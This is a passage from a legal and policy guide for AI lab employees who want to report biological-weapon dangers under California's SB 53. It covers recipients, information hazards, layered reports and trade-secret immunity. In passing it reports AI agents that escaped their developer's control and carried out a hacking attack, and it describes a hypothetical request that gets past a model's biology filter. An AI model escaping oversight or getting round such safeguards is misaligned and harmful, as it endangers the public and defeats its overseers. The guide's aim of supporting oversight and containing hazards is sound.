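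SB 53's protection for danger reports may have a second gap. It lists the reporter's superiors and certain covered employees as recipients, but doesn't mention the anonymous process. An in-house lawyer or outside hotline company that receives anonymous reports might be neither. A court would probably hesitate to leave someone unprotected for using a process that the same section requires, but the employee can avoid the argument by also sending the concern to a manager, though that would give up anonymity.

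OpenAI released its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, a few months after the controversy over its exit agreements. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy adopted that month, Anthropic promised a process for staff to report breaches of the policy anonymously to the executive in charge of it, or to the board if the report concerned that executive's own conduct. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

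Both documents predate SB 53. A danger to the public also may not breach company policy. For example, a model could pass every test its developer had promised to run and still seem dangerous to the person who ran them. An employee should therefore check whether the current process accepts reports of danger to the public, who reads them first, and whether the company has promised not to try to identify the reporter.

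### The Attorney General and the hotline

The Attorney General is the only state official SB 53 names to receive danger reports. Covered employees may also use the whistleblower hotline that the Attorney General's office runs under an older law. The hotline is for workers in every industry, so the person who answers may know nothing about AI or biology.

According to LawAI, the Attorney General is directed to refer hotline calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. Unlike a complaint about unpaid wages, a report that a model gives dangerous biological help has no obvious agency to go to, and a referral may put it in front of people the caller didn't choose. The caller should therefore give no technical detail on the phone and ask for a contact who can arrange a secure way to send it.

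LawAI also warns that reports to the state come with no requirement of anonymity or confidentiality. That seems slightly too strong, since the hotline statute, section 1102.7 of the Labor Code, requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential, though only during the initial review. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, so a journalist or a competitor cannot simply request them.

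The California Attorney General can demand documents and sue. In late September 2026, the office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI as part of its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and other incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The office also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

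A subpoena works best when the investigator knows what to ask for. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI responded with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The state still learned something, since the California Attorney General says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An employee can help investigators without handing over a test report. Telling them that the report exists, and roughly when it was written, makes it much harder for a company to send blog posts instead.

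The Attorney General's powers are less clear when a company creates a danger without breaking any law. LawAI wrote in early 2026 that the office had no clear mandate in that situation. The November lawsuit against OpenAI suggests a possible way around the problem, because it seeks to end what the state calls a "public nuisance" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*). If a court accepts that careless testing of a dangerous model can be a public nuisance, the office could use the same theory against a developer that ignores a biological danger. However, the state sued OpenAI after an attack, and a judge may be less receptive when nothing has happened yet.

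An employee who can honestly report both a danger and a violation should do so. The danger explains why the matter is urgent, and the violation gives the office receiving the report a stronger legal basis for acting. Employees can also report violations to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, but LawAI says that office lacks clear power to make a company change what it does.

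The Attorney General's office has said very little about SB 53, and it does not appear to have announced any case that began with a whistleblower under the act. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the act when it released a coding model. A representative told Fortune (2026) that the office was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but could not confirm or deny any investigation. An insider can expect the same silence after making a report, even if someone has read it.

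By August, legislators did not seem to know much more. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

The state's suit against OpenAI, brought under other laws, does not appear to have come from a protected report either. The introduction to the complaint does not mention a whistleblower. It quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but it does so as if quoting a published opinion, with no sign of a confidential tip. The state says OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Similar conduct involving catastrophic risk could support a violation report.

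The annual summary due from January 2027 will give a reporter little information about their own case. It goes to the Legislature and the Governor, and according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Attorney General must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, public safety, trade secrets or national security.

### Federal agencies

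SB 53 protects a danger report to any "federal authority" and does not define the term. Several agencies deal with biological threats, but their powers mostly concern people, laboratories or voluntary testing:

- The FBI investigates biological weapons crimes. It is the right recipient when the evidence points to a person who may be trying to build a weapon, for example a user whose conversations suggest a real plan. It can seek warrants. A model that would help such a person, if one came along, is not in itself a crime.
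- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has tested models for biological risk under voluntary agreements with developers. Its staff are more likely than most officials to understand an uplift result, but they cannot order a company to withdraw a model.
- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture oversee laboratories that hold especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. They have scientific expertise but no authority over an AI developer's release decisions.

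LawAI concludes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over the catastrophic risks SB 53 describes. A report to a federal agency may therefore reach an official who understands the problem but can't act on it, or one who has strong powers but is focused on finding a suspect.

A whistleblower could report to the Federal Trade Commission if a company has misled its customers. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted reports that the commission was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices public companies' filings, could be relevant if a listed company gave investors a false description of its biological safeguards. It allows anonymous tips from people who have a lawyer, according to Encode's *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide for technology workers.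 The first reader at either agency is unlikely to be a biology expert, so the report should focus on the false statement.

### Members of Congress and other legislators

LawAI points out that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. An employee who reports a danger to a representative could therefore lose a retaliation case that they would have won after sending the same letter to the FBI. Section 1102.5 also covers reports of violations to a public body conducting "an investigation, hearing, or inquiry", which fits a committee hearing better than an email to a member's office.

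Committees can issue subpoenas, but individual members can only request information. Mission Local reported in September that members had demanded key records about the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI "to little avail". A congressional office also has reasons to publicize what it learns. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, and it would be hard to stop one from reading a document aloud. A legislator can do a lot knowing only that tests found a danger and that the company described the tests differently, without seeing the test answers.

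Before a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, Speaker Julie Menin also encouraged current and former AI employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially", according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026). A city council is neither the Attorney General nor a federal authority, so SB 53 would not protect a Californian who accepted the invitation to report a danger, even confidentially. Section 1102.5 might protect testimony about a violation.

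### Lawyers and support groups

A lawyer can tell an employee whether they are covered, whether their evidence amounts to reasonable cause, and which recipient is safest, all before the employer knows anything is happening. The lawyer can also contact an agency on the employee's behalf without naming them. However, a lawyer cannot fix a model or force anyone to produce documents.

Encode's guide, which whistleblower lawyers vetted in July 2025, lists several places to find help. The National Whistleblower Center offers free referrals to private lawyers. The Government Accountability Project has represented more than 8,000 whistleblowers. Psst.org runs a secure system where people can deposit information, and The Signals Network supports whistleblowers who decide to talk to the press.

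These groups mainly handle documents about wrongdoing, which differ from dangerous biological material. Even a secure deposit creates another copy that someone could steal. The employee can explain the legal problem without sharing that material, by saying that a model gave what a specialist considers expert-level help and that the company has not acted. Encode also warns people to consider trade secrets before they disclose anything. Employees should not assume they can send a lawyer anything, and should first ask what the lawyer needs.

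### The press and the warnings of autumn 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a little-known engineer who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. Izaguirre (2026) reports in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that the posts drew worldwide attention. Days later the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said they agreed that AI development should slow down.

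Coxon testified before the New York City Council on October 5. Chen had listed other whistleblowers due to speak, including Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024. Coxon told the council that companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes", according to AFP's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). He thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. Gioino's *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk was.

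These warnings drew more attention in a few weeks than most confidential reports ever will. Their effect is harder to judge, because Coxon's posts were one of several pressures. The executives spoke after a summer of hacking incidents and after more than 1,000 AI employees had signed a letter on slowing development. In late September President Trump signed an agreement on voluntary steps that, according to Izaguirre, largely lets the companies police themselves.

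The reported warnings were about the industry's direction, and people could judge them without seeing anything secret. Someone who tests models for biological risks usually has a narrower claim, that a particular model gives dangerous help or that a particular filter fails. Journalists will want to verify it, and a reporter, an editor, the outlet's lawyers and an outside scientist may all see the material before publication. Malicious readers may learn which model to try even from a story with no technical content. The harm is smaller if the company has already fixed the problem, but the story is then also less urgent.

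Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists journalists or the public as recipients of protected disclosures, and LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when the danger is imminent. SB 53 stops a frontier developer from using a contract to block protected disclosures, but it doesn't permit anyone to break a confidentiality agreement by calling a reporter. Encode says that such agreements cannot stop people from reporting unlawful activity to the government, but that people should consult a lawyer before making a disclosure that might conflict with one.

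Former employees like Coxon no longer have a job to lose, though they may still have contracts and equity at stake. A current employee who wants to speak publicly about biological risks is safest discussing policy, such as the need for outside testing, and disclosing specific results only to a protected recipient.

### Inside first, or outside?

The reasons to report internally first are unusually strong in biology. Only the developer can turn the filter back on or withdraw the model the same day, and its specialists can check the evidence without sending it outside the company. Anthropic contained the contractors' unauthorized access 90 minutes after learning of it. An internal report may also reveal an innocent explanation, such as a second safeguard that the tester did not know about. If the company does nothing, the reporter can use the written warning as evidence when going to the next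 recipient.

The argument against reporting internally first is that the company learns early who is worried and about what. It can then restrict the employee's access to the evidence, prepare a case for dismissal, or reword a policy before an official sees it. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. If that is true, having information inside a company does not ensure that anyone acts on it.

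On balance, an employee should usually start inside when a quick technical fix is possible and the recipient did not make the decision in question. If the problem is a false public statement approved by senior management, it makes more sense to begin with a lawyer and the Attorney General, because there is nothing technical to fix and the people in charge already know. A covered employee with a biological concern could proceed as follows:

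1. If dangerous help is reaching users now, tell whoever can shut it off, through the company's emergency security route if it has one. If a particular person seems to be planning an attack, ask the company to contact the FBI immediately, and contact the FBI directly if it delays.
2. Talk to an independent lawyer before sending anything outside, and as early as possible if a dispute seems likely. Describe the biology only by category. A contractor should do this before making any report that goes beyond the job, because SB 53 may offer no protection at all.
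3. Send a manager or an authorized covered colleague a short written warning that says the danger is to the public. If they are part of the problem, or the reporter needs anonymity, use the anonymous process instead, after checking that the evidence meets the "reasonable cause" standard.
4. Set a date for going further. The first monthly update is a sensible limit for a problem that can wait, but a planned release should bring the date forward. Nothing in SB 53 obliges the employee to wait for an update.
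5. If the company does not act, report to the Attorney General, and add a federal agency only if it has a power or expertise that the state lacks. Name any suspected violation as well as the danger, and ask how to deliver sensitive evidence before sending it.
6. Approach a legislator if officials will not respond, preferably through a formal inquiry and with legal advice. Leave the press until last, and give it nothing that would help someone repeat the result.

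## Writing a report that warns without instructing

The reporter has to give any recipient of a biological warning enough information to act on without revealing how to make a weapon. This is easier than it sounds, because an official trying to stop a dangerous release mostly needs names, dates and document titles, and almost none of that would help someone build one.

### What the recipient needs

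A reporter can answer the official's fairly routine questions without including any technical biology. The official needs to know which company and which version of which model the report concerns. They also need to know what the test measured, what threshold the company had set, and whether the model crossed it. The remaining questions are who knew, what the company then told the public, which safeguard failed, and where the company keeps the evidence.

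*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar list for reports to a proposed government clearing house. The list includes the developer's name, an identifier for the model, the tests and their results, the safeguards, the computing power used in training, and a mark showing how sensitive the report is. A California official could use the computing figure to confirm that SB 53 applies to the company. The list leaves out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, which thieves might want for a competing system. An insider can leave these out too, because they don't show the danger.

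A report can describe test results in general terms. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers report biological test results under broad headings, along with how far the model improves on methods that don't use AI. A tester can state that a model crossed the expert threshold under one heading without reproducing any of its answers. The comparison also matters legally, since SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already public.

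The reporter should say how often the safeguard failed. Ordinary software either has a particular vulnerability or doesn't, but *FLARE-AI* (2026) explains that AI models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. A model might refuse a request nine times and answer it on the tenth. If the report omits the number of attempts and the exact model version, the company could repeat the test once, get a refusal and call the complaint mistaken.

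Four things don't belong in an ordinary report because they could help an attacker: the model's answers, the prompts that defeated the safeguards, any laboratory protocol, and any route to harm that others have overlooked. People rarely include a protocol by accident, but they can more easily reveal an overlooked route, because naming it may take only a few words.

### How a few words can be a hazard

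Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, classifies dangerous information partly by how it is conveyed. A **data hazard** comes from specific data, such as a blueprint. An **idea hazard** comes from a general idea, even without the details. An **attention hazard** comes from pointing at something already known, which marks it as important.

A transcript of the model's answers is a data hazard, and a careful reporter will remove it. But the same reporter may leave in an idea hazard, such as a sentence saying which route the specialists had underestimated. Bostrom argues that a suitably prepared person may need no more guidance than the idea, and that merely showing something to be possible can encourage others to try it. Even if the route is in a textbook, saying that it alarmed the experts creates an attention hazard, because an attacker otherwise has to search among countless ways to do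 harm. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) describes deliberate misuse as starting with an "ideation" step, which can include choosing a type of weapon and a target, and a careless pointer could help an attacker with that step.

There is some historical evidence that public concern about a weapon can encourage others to pursue it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) write in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that Japan took Western powers' public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols as a sign that such weapons were useful, and that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own program. Neither signal contained technical instructions. Two cases can't show how often this happens, and many public warnings have presumably inspired nobody.

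Lewis and colleagues also suggest how to judge whether a detail is hazardous. They compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which a piece is more hazardous if it is hard to find and few others are missing. It is more hazardous still if it makes up for something the attacker lacks, such as skill or money. They advise caution when it is unclear how hazardous a detail is. This advice will often apply, because a reporter seldom knows which pieces other people already have.

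The risk of including a detail also depends on who is likely to misuse it. A few sophisticated adversaries would probably find an easy idea themselves, so publishing it adds little risk from them, but a large number of unskilled ones might never get past that step alone. Concern about biological uplift from chatbots is largely about the unskilled group, so the fact that any expert would know a detail is a poor reason to include it.

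A report's tone can also cause trouble. Bostrom uses **evocation hazard** for the risk that a vivid presentation stirs up harmful states of mind that dry prose would not, and **signaling hazard** for the risk from what a message implies about its sender. He notes that serious people avoid some topics because cranks like them. A tester who describes cities full of corpses runs both risks. A dry page with a date and a score is less likely to excite the wrong reader, and an official is more likely to take it seriously.

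Hiding information clumsily can backfire, because an adversary who notices may conclude that it is valuable. The reporter should therefore write a safe version of the report from scratch rather than black out parts of a dangerous one. Black bars can lead people to look for the original, and may show how long each missing passage is.

### Three layers

A reporter can divide the material by what a leak would cost:

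- **The summary** explains the danger, the suspected violation and what the company has done. It should do little harm if a clerk forwards it to the wrong office.
- **The pointers** identify the model and the records that an investigator can demand from the company. They go only to the office handling the case.
- **The technical annex** holds whatever a specialist must see to check the claim. The reporter offers it to a named, qualified person and does not attach it to anything.

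Scientists already use arrangements like this. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the company published research involving hazardous methods. It worked with IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, to sort data and code into tiers, from low-risk summaries to critical software. Anyone requesting restricted material must give their identity, affiliation and purpose, and an expert committee reviews the request. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favored a similar division for AI risk models, with broad findings for many readers and detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. They suggested that a recipient's security clearance or legal mandate could determine how much it receives.

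An employee can ask who will read the annex, even though they can't set up an expert committee. Kolt and colleagues want government recipients to have secure systems, technical competence, the authority to act, and independence. One office may not have all of these, so the annex may need a different reader from the summary. The agency, rather than the employee, has to work out how to receive and store such material.

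In most cases the company already has the test log that would serve as the annex, so the reporter only needs to know where it is.

### One case, two drafts

Suppose a biosecurity tester at a large California developer finds that a certain style of request gets past a newly released model's filter and elicits expert-level help with one stage of making a biological weapon. Two of the three specialists who grade the answers share the tester's concern. The tester's manager does nothing for three weeks, while the company publishes a statement that the filter worked well in testing.

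The tester emails the Attorney General and copies a journalist. The subject line names the model and calls its biology filter useless. The message quotes the request that worked, includes the model's best answer, and explains why the field has underrated this route. The tester attaches the full test report, downloaded from the company's server, and promises to publish everything in 45 days unless the company withdraws the model.

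The draft is alarming, but it doesn't mention the date of the test, the warning to the manager or the company's false statement. An investigator would have to write back to ask for those facts, which are the most useful, and the dangerous details would already be in at least two inboxes.

The idea of a deadline comes from cybersecurity, where the US agency CISA may disclose a flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, doubts that such countdowns suit biology, because some weaknesses may have no fix. Millett is writing about software that screens synthetic DNA orders, but the reasoning applies here too. A whistleblower can instead set a date for going to the next protected recipient, which keeps up the pressure without threatening to publish a hazard.

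A layered version could begin with this summary:

> I test AI models for biological risk at [company]. In an internal test in May, one of its public models gave expert-level help relevant to biological weapons. The safeguard against this failed in 6 of 20 attempts. Two of three specialists graded the help above the company's threshold and found nothing similar in public sources. I believe the model creates a foreseeable risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The company has since said the safeguard worked in testing, which I believe is false. I warned my manager in writing on June 2. The model is still available.

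The pointers would go on a separate page:

> The model is [name, version and release date]. Please ask the company for the complete results of biology test 14, the specialists' grading sheets, my message of June 2 with any replies, and all drafts of the public statement about the safeguard. The evaluation team keeps the test log in its archive.

In place of an annex, the tester would write:

> The requests and answers are hazardous. I have not copied them and will not send them by email. Please name a biosecurity specialist who can examine them, and I will explain where they are and what to look for.

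The summary follows the wording of SB 53 closely so that a lawyer who doesn't know biology can see why the report might qualify for protection. It leaves out the model's name because an attacker who learned that the filter was broken would then know which model to target. The tester can move the name into the summary once the company has repaired the filter. If the company has only one public model, leaving out the name achieves little, and the tester should treat the summary as sensitive too.

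An anonymous reporter would have to be less specific. "Two of three specialists" narrows the author down to very few people, and "I warned my manager" identifies the author. The reporter could say that specialists disagreed and that management knew, and rely on the grading sheets for the details.

The tester should not run extra attempts at home to get a more impressive number, or build anything to prove that the advice works. Millett recommends taking as few steps as possible toward a real biological hazard and warns that acquiring a dangerous agent, or even part of one, can be a crime whatever the motive. The tester should also not try the same request on a competitor's model without that company's consent. AI flaws often affect several models, so the competitor's model may well have the same weakness, but an official can ask the company to check privately.

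### Will anyone believe it?

The layered report is politely worded and easy to ignore. Ganz and Koch warn that an agency without ready access to AI expertise may respond weakly.

Withholding detail can also hide a mistake and make a danger harder to assess. Lewis and colleagues describe scientists who reported a new form of a toxin and, with a journal's agreement, kept its genetic sequence out of the public record as a precaution, because they believed no treatment existed. Withholding it limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained samples, their results contradicted the original claims about how different the toxin was and whether existing treatments worked.

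Corroboration can make up for some of the missing detail. A second specialist can confirm having read the answers and graded them above the threshold, without repeating them. Finding that person is risky, because a colleague may tell the company. Many people also wait for someone else to act first. Mark MacGann, a former Uber executive who became a whistleblower, admits he waited months for concerned colleagues to come forward, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. GIJN describes Psst.org's deposit system as one attempt to make coming forward easier. But two witnesses who read the same transcript may make the same error, so the company's own records are still worth demanding.

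An expert intermediary can examine the annex under agreed conditions, so that the official doesn't have to read it, and report only a conclusion, for example that the answers go well beyond public sources. Kolt and colleagues say such experts need a "security mindset" as well as knowledge of the field. Specialists can grade the same model very differently, so having two experts answer the same written questions separately would give the official a better idea of how much is in doubt.

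An on-site inspection is a stronger check. A qualified inspector reads the log at the company, watches staff repeat the test on the same version of the model, and leaves without a copy. This may require the company's consent or a court order. Because the company runs the test, it could demonstrate a repaired model, so the pointers should include the version and date. O'Brien and colleagues imagine an even stronger check for a biological design tool, in which a government laboratory tests the finding itself. They treat whistleblowing as the fallback in that scenario if the developer fails to pass on what researchers found.

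These replies don't fully answer the objection, since they all depend on an official who is willing to make a phone call. But an official who won't check a claim is unlikely to understand a transcript either. Sending the transcript would risk a leak and probably wouldn't make the official much more likely to believe the claim.

### Getting an opinion before reporting

Some testers will want to know whether they are right before they accuse anyone. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs a free service for this, which it launched in December 2024 under its earlier name, OAISIS. OAISIS wrote in *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) that a year of research had found the lack of a trusted, neutral resource to be a major obstacle.

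According to AIWI's *Third Opinion*, a person submits a question through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. The question must not contain confidential information or identify the person or the employer. Staff help refine it, usually in an anonymous call, and look for independent experts, whom the person can suggest or reject. The experts accept confidentiality terms before they see the question. Staff then pass answers and follow-up questions between the person and the experts. The service stores no email address, so the person has to log in to check for replies. It deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

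AIWI gives the invented example of Tom, whose lab does not publish its model evaluations. He first asks whether it should. AIWI's staff help him ask instead when any lab should publish them and what precedents exist. A biosecurity tester could likewise ask what pattern of expert grades should delay a release, or how many failures make a safeguard unreliable, because the answers depend on a threshold and not on the biology.

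The service suits this kind of doubt better than an emergency. Answers can take weeks, and AIWI does not guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. It says perfect security is impossible, and advises people to keep off work computers and to disguise their writing style with an AI model running on their own machine. Experts may let a question inform their own research, so a question that describes an overlooked route to harm could spread the idea even if everyone follows the rules. The expert never sees the evidence, so a reassuring answer applies only to the situation as the person described it.

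*Launching Third Opinion* says the service isn't a whistleblowing channel and doesn't support sharing confidential information. According to AIWI's *Contact Hub*, someone who needs an expert to look at the real case can go through a lawyer or an established support organization, which can request technical guidance from AIWI's experts.

Michael Stebbins, then director of biology policy at the Federation of American Scientists, had described a more ambitious version years earlier in the federation's *The “What if?” of Dual-Use Research Awareness*. He observed that training every life scientist to recognize dangerous research would make them all potential whistleblowers, with nowhere independent to take their worries. He proposed a secure website, run outside government, where scientists could report concerns and get advice. Staff would send each question to suitable scientists, ethicists,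 lawyers or police advisers without revealing who had asked it.

Besides giving advice, staff of Stebbins's system could have approached law enforcement on a scientist's behalf, and anyone reporting an imminent threat would automatically have received instructions on whom to contact. Such instructions would serve a frightened tester better than a wait of several weeks. But secrecy would have been weaker, because Stebbins promised only partial anonymity and users would have had to accept that the managers might have a legal duty to inform the authorities. He also thought it virtually certain that someone would eventually use the system to slow a competitor or take revenge. In 2024 Millett was still calling for a safe and reliable infrastructure for reporting biosecurity weaknesses, so the gap Stebbins described apparently remained.

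### What a reporter may take

The careless tester also downloaded a company report. This creates another copy of dangerous information and gives the employer a reason to talk about theft instead of safety.

Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code gives people immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law for certain confidential disclosures. The disclosure must be made to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, and "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". People may also include trade secrets in a court filing if they file it under seal. Contractors and consultants count as employees under this section, so a freelance tester not covered by SB 53 can still have this immunity.

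Congress added the immunity to stop employers from using trade-secret lawsuits to "bully whistleblowers", according to the law firm Troutman. Wallerstein and Stabile's *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation* describes a recent case that read the immunity to cover state claims as well as federal ones. Employers must mention the immunity in contracts that govern confidential information, or refer in those contracts to a policy on reporting violations. An employer that does neither may lose the right to extra damages and attorney fees if it sues the employee.

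The phrase "violation of law" creates a difficulty for biological warnings. Suppose the company has followed its framework and said nothing false, but the tester reasonably believes that the model is dangerous. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports that danger to the Attorney General, but the federal immunity does not extend to trade secrets in the report, because the tester suspects no violation. The tester is unlikely to have committed a crime, since the main federal offense of trade secret theft requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically. A civil suit is a more realistic threat. This is another reason to name a violation when the tester honestly suspects one, and to keep trade secrets out of any report that concerns only a danger.

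The word "solely" creates another risk. A tester who sends the same file to an official and a journalist has no immunity for the journalist's copy, and will find it harder to argue that the official's copy was sent for a single purpose. Independent experts are not on the list of recipients either, so an expert who needs to see confidential material should receive it through the agency, and only after a lawyer has checked the arrangement.

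The immunity covers disclosing a secret but does not authorize acts that other laws forbid, and the statute gives unlawful access to material as an example. Opening a colleague's restricted folder to find better evidence could therefore be illegal even if the contents prove the tester right. The immunity also does not cancel a confidentiality agreement, because it applies only to liability under trade-secret law. SB 53 may separately stop the company from enforcing the agreement against a protected report, but it has its own conditions.

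It is usually safer to leave the files where they are and note their titles, dates and locations. Some employees will worry that the company will delete the records once it learns of a complaint. A lawyer can send a letter demanding that the company preserve them, but the letter reveals that someone has complained. If the risk of deletion seems high, the employee can ask the lawyer to contact the Attorney General first, so that the state can demand the records before the company knows which ones matter.

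## Receiving, storing and passing on a hazardous report

Once a report reaches a government office, its author no longer controls who reads it. When the California Legislature passed SB 53, it justified keeping employees' reports from the public by finding that their release could put people in danger or "compromise the response to an incident". But the act mainly controls what the state may publish or pass on, and lets officials decide almost everything about how reports are handled inside the office.

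The tester in the invented case could send the California Attorney General the layered version of the report, with a safe summary, a page of pointers and an offer to show a specialist the hazardous answers. A leak of that version would do limited harm. But the office also has to be ready to handle hazardous material, because other whistleblowers will be less careful about what they leave out, and a successful investigation will probably lead officials to the test log.

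### The inbox

The tester first has to work out where to send the report. Someone looking for a way to report under SB 53 may well find the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which offers a secure portal for confidential reports. The portal takes reports of critical safety incidents and companies' summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. A biological danger that has not yet hurt anyone fits neither category. Cal OES must review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so a misfiled warning could go unread. SB 53 also doesn't list Cal OES as a recipient for danger reports.

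SB 53 creates no portal for reports to the Attorney General, but it lets covered employees use the older telephone hotline. For biological risks, a call is safer than a written report in one respect, because the caller cannot attach a transcript. The act does not require the Attorney General to offer encryption or to keep reports off the ordinary email system. If an employee emails a full test report to a general address, copies will exist in the sender's outbox, on the state's mail server and in its backups before any official opens the message. The office could prevent much of this by telling people, wherever it publishes its contact details, not to send technical biology until someone asks for it.

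### The first reader

The first person to open the report has to judge whether it is urgent and whether it is itself hazardous. SB 53 does not require this person to have biosecurity training. In early 2026, LawAI urged the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services to get access to specialized expertise and to work closely together on emerging threats.

An untrained reader might set aside a dry summary they don't understand, or forward an alarming one to several colleagues to ask what it means. A dangerous detail would spread most easily within the office through such forwarding. A simple rule would help, under which anyone who finds technical biology in a message stops reading, restricts access to the file and calls a specialist.

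SB 53 has a good storage rule for reports about companies' internal use of models. The Office of Emergency Services must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and must protect the reports from unauthorized access. No matching duty covers employees' reports, although they seem more likely than a company's summary to contain a raw test result. The Attorney General could adopt the same rule for employees' reports as office policy without waiting for the Legislature.

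The first reader also needs a quick way to reach someone who can act. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which imagines a government-run AI program, points to CRITIC, a federal system for urgent national security warnings. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still runs drills that aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes. A state law office can't copy a classified network, but it can give its hotline staff the number of an official on duty at night and practice using it.

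### The outside expert

Few law offices employ anyone who can judge biological uplift, so the Attorney General will probably need outside experts. SB 53 doesn't provide for them or set any conditions for them. Many people qualified to read a transcript also work for or advise AI developers. An expert might recognize the test or the tester's style, and might have a reason to tell a friend at the company.

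Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a process that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses for technical disagreements among its staff. A panel of three reviews the complaint, ideally people with relevant expertise who are outside the complainant's chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a surrogate could speak for the complainant to keep their identity from the panel, and that the complainant should be able to appeal. This process is meant to settle the question, whereas many dissent channels only make leaders aware of it. SB 53's route to the Attorney General is closer to those channels, because nobody has to tell the reporter whether the warning was right.

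A panel would suit biology because specialists often disagree, and the surrogate could answer questions about how the tester ran the test. But three people would read the material instead of one. The office could limit the added risk by having them read it in the same secure room, without phones, and write down only their conclusions. The model is less attractive legally. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using such channels, and that the federal Office of Special Counsel considers it "untested" whether whistleblower law protects those who do.

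### Passing the report to another agency

The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may each send a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Before sending a report, either office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Passing on dangerous biological information poses a risk to public safety, and often to national security.

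SB 53 requires an official only to consider the risks strongly, so the official could do that and still send the whole file. The act also sets no conditions for the recipient, so a federal agency or a legislator's office could store the report on an ordinary shared drive or forward it again. The list of risks includes the company's trade secrets but omits the employee's identity, which the Legislature did protect in the rules for the annual report.

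A covered employee's telephone report arguably falls under two different rules. Under the hotline statute, California Labor Code section 1102.7, the Attorney General "shall refer" calls to the appropriate authority, while under SB 53 the office "may" transmit employees' reports. The office can probably satisfy both by referring a short description of the call and withholding anything hazardous.

The same method would work for written reports. The office sends the summary, asks the receiving agency to name a qualified reader, and invites that person to come and examine the rest. This is slower than email, so it doesn't suit a case where someone seems to be planning an attack. In that case, the FBI would need the suspect's details immediately but could wait for most of the biology.

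A report can also move within the California Attorney General's Office. The office receives warnings about OpenAI and is also suing the company, according to its *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The office's trial lawyers may want to use a relevant report as evidence, and a lawsuit can expose information that is not available through a records request.

### Records requests

The Attorney General's office has resisted requests for information about its hotline before. Bishop writes in *What, If Anything, Is The Attorney General's Office Hiding?* that he asked in 2015 how many calls the hotline had received. The office refused, then gave him the figures after several emails. When he asked for more, it refused again and cited its duty to hold hotline information in confidence. Bishop pointed out that the office had left out the beginning of the sentence it cited, which limits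 this duty to "the initial review" of a call. He thought the limit made sense, since enforcing the law may eventually require disclosure.

SB 53 gives covered employees' reports a firmer basis for secrecy. It exempts them from the California Public Records Act with no time limit, so the office would not have to stretch the hotline statute to protect the tester. There are still gaps:

- The exemption covers only reports that covered employees make under SB 53's whistleblower provisions. An engineer outside the safety team who reports a violation under section 1102.5 would have to hope that another exemption applies, such as the one for the Attorney General's investigative files.
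- A covered employee who sends a danger report to the Office of Emergency Services by mistake may lose the exemption, because SB 53 doesn't list that office as a recipient.
- An exemption generally allows an agency to refuse a request. It doesn't forbid the agency to release the record.
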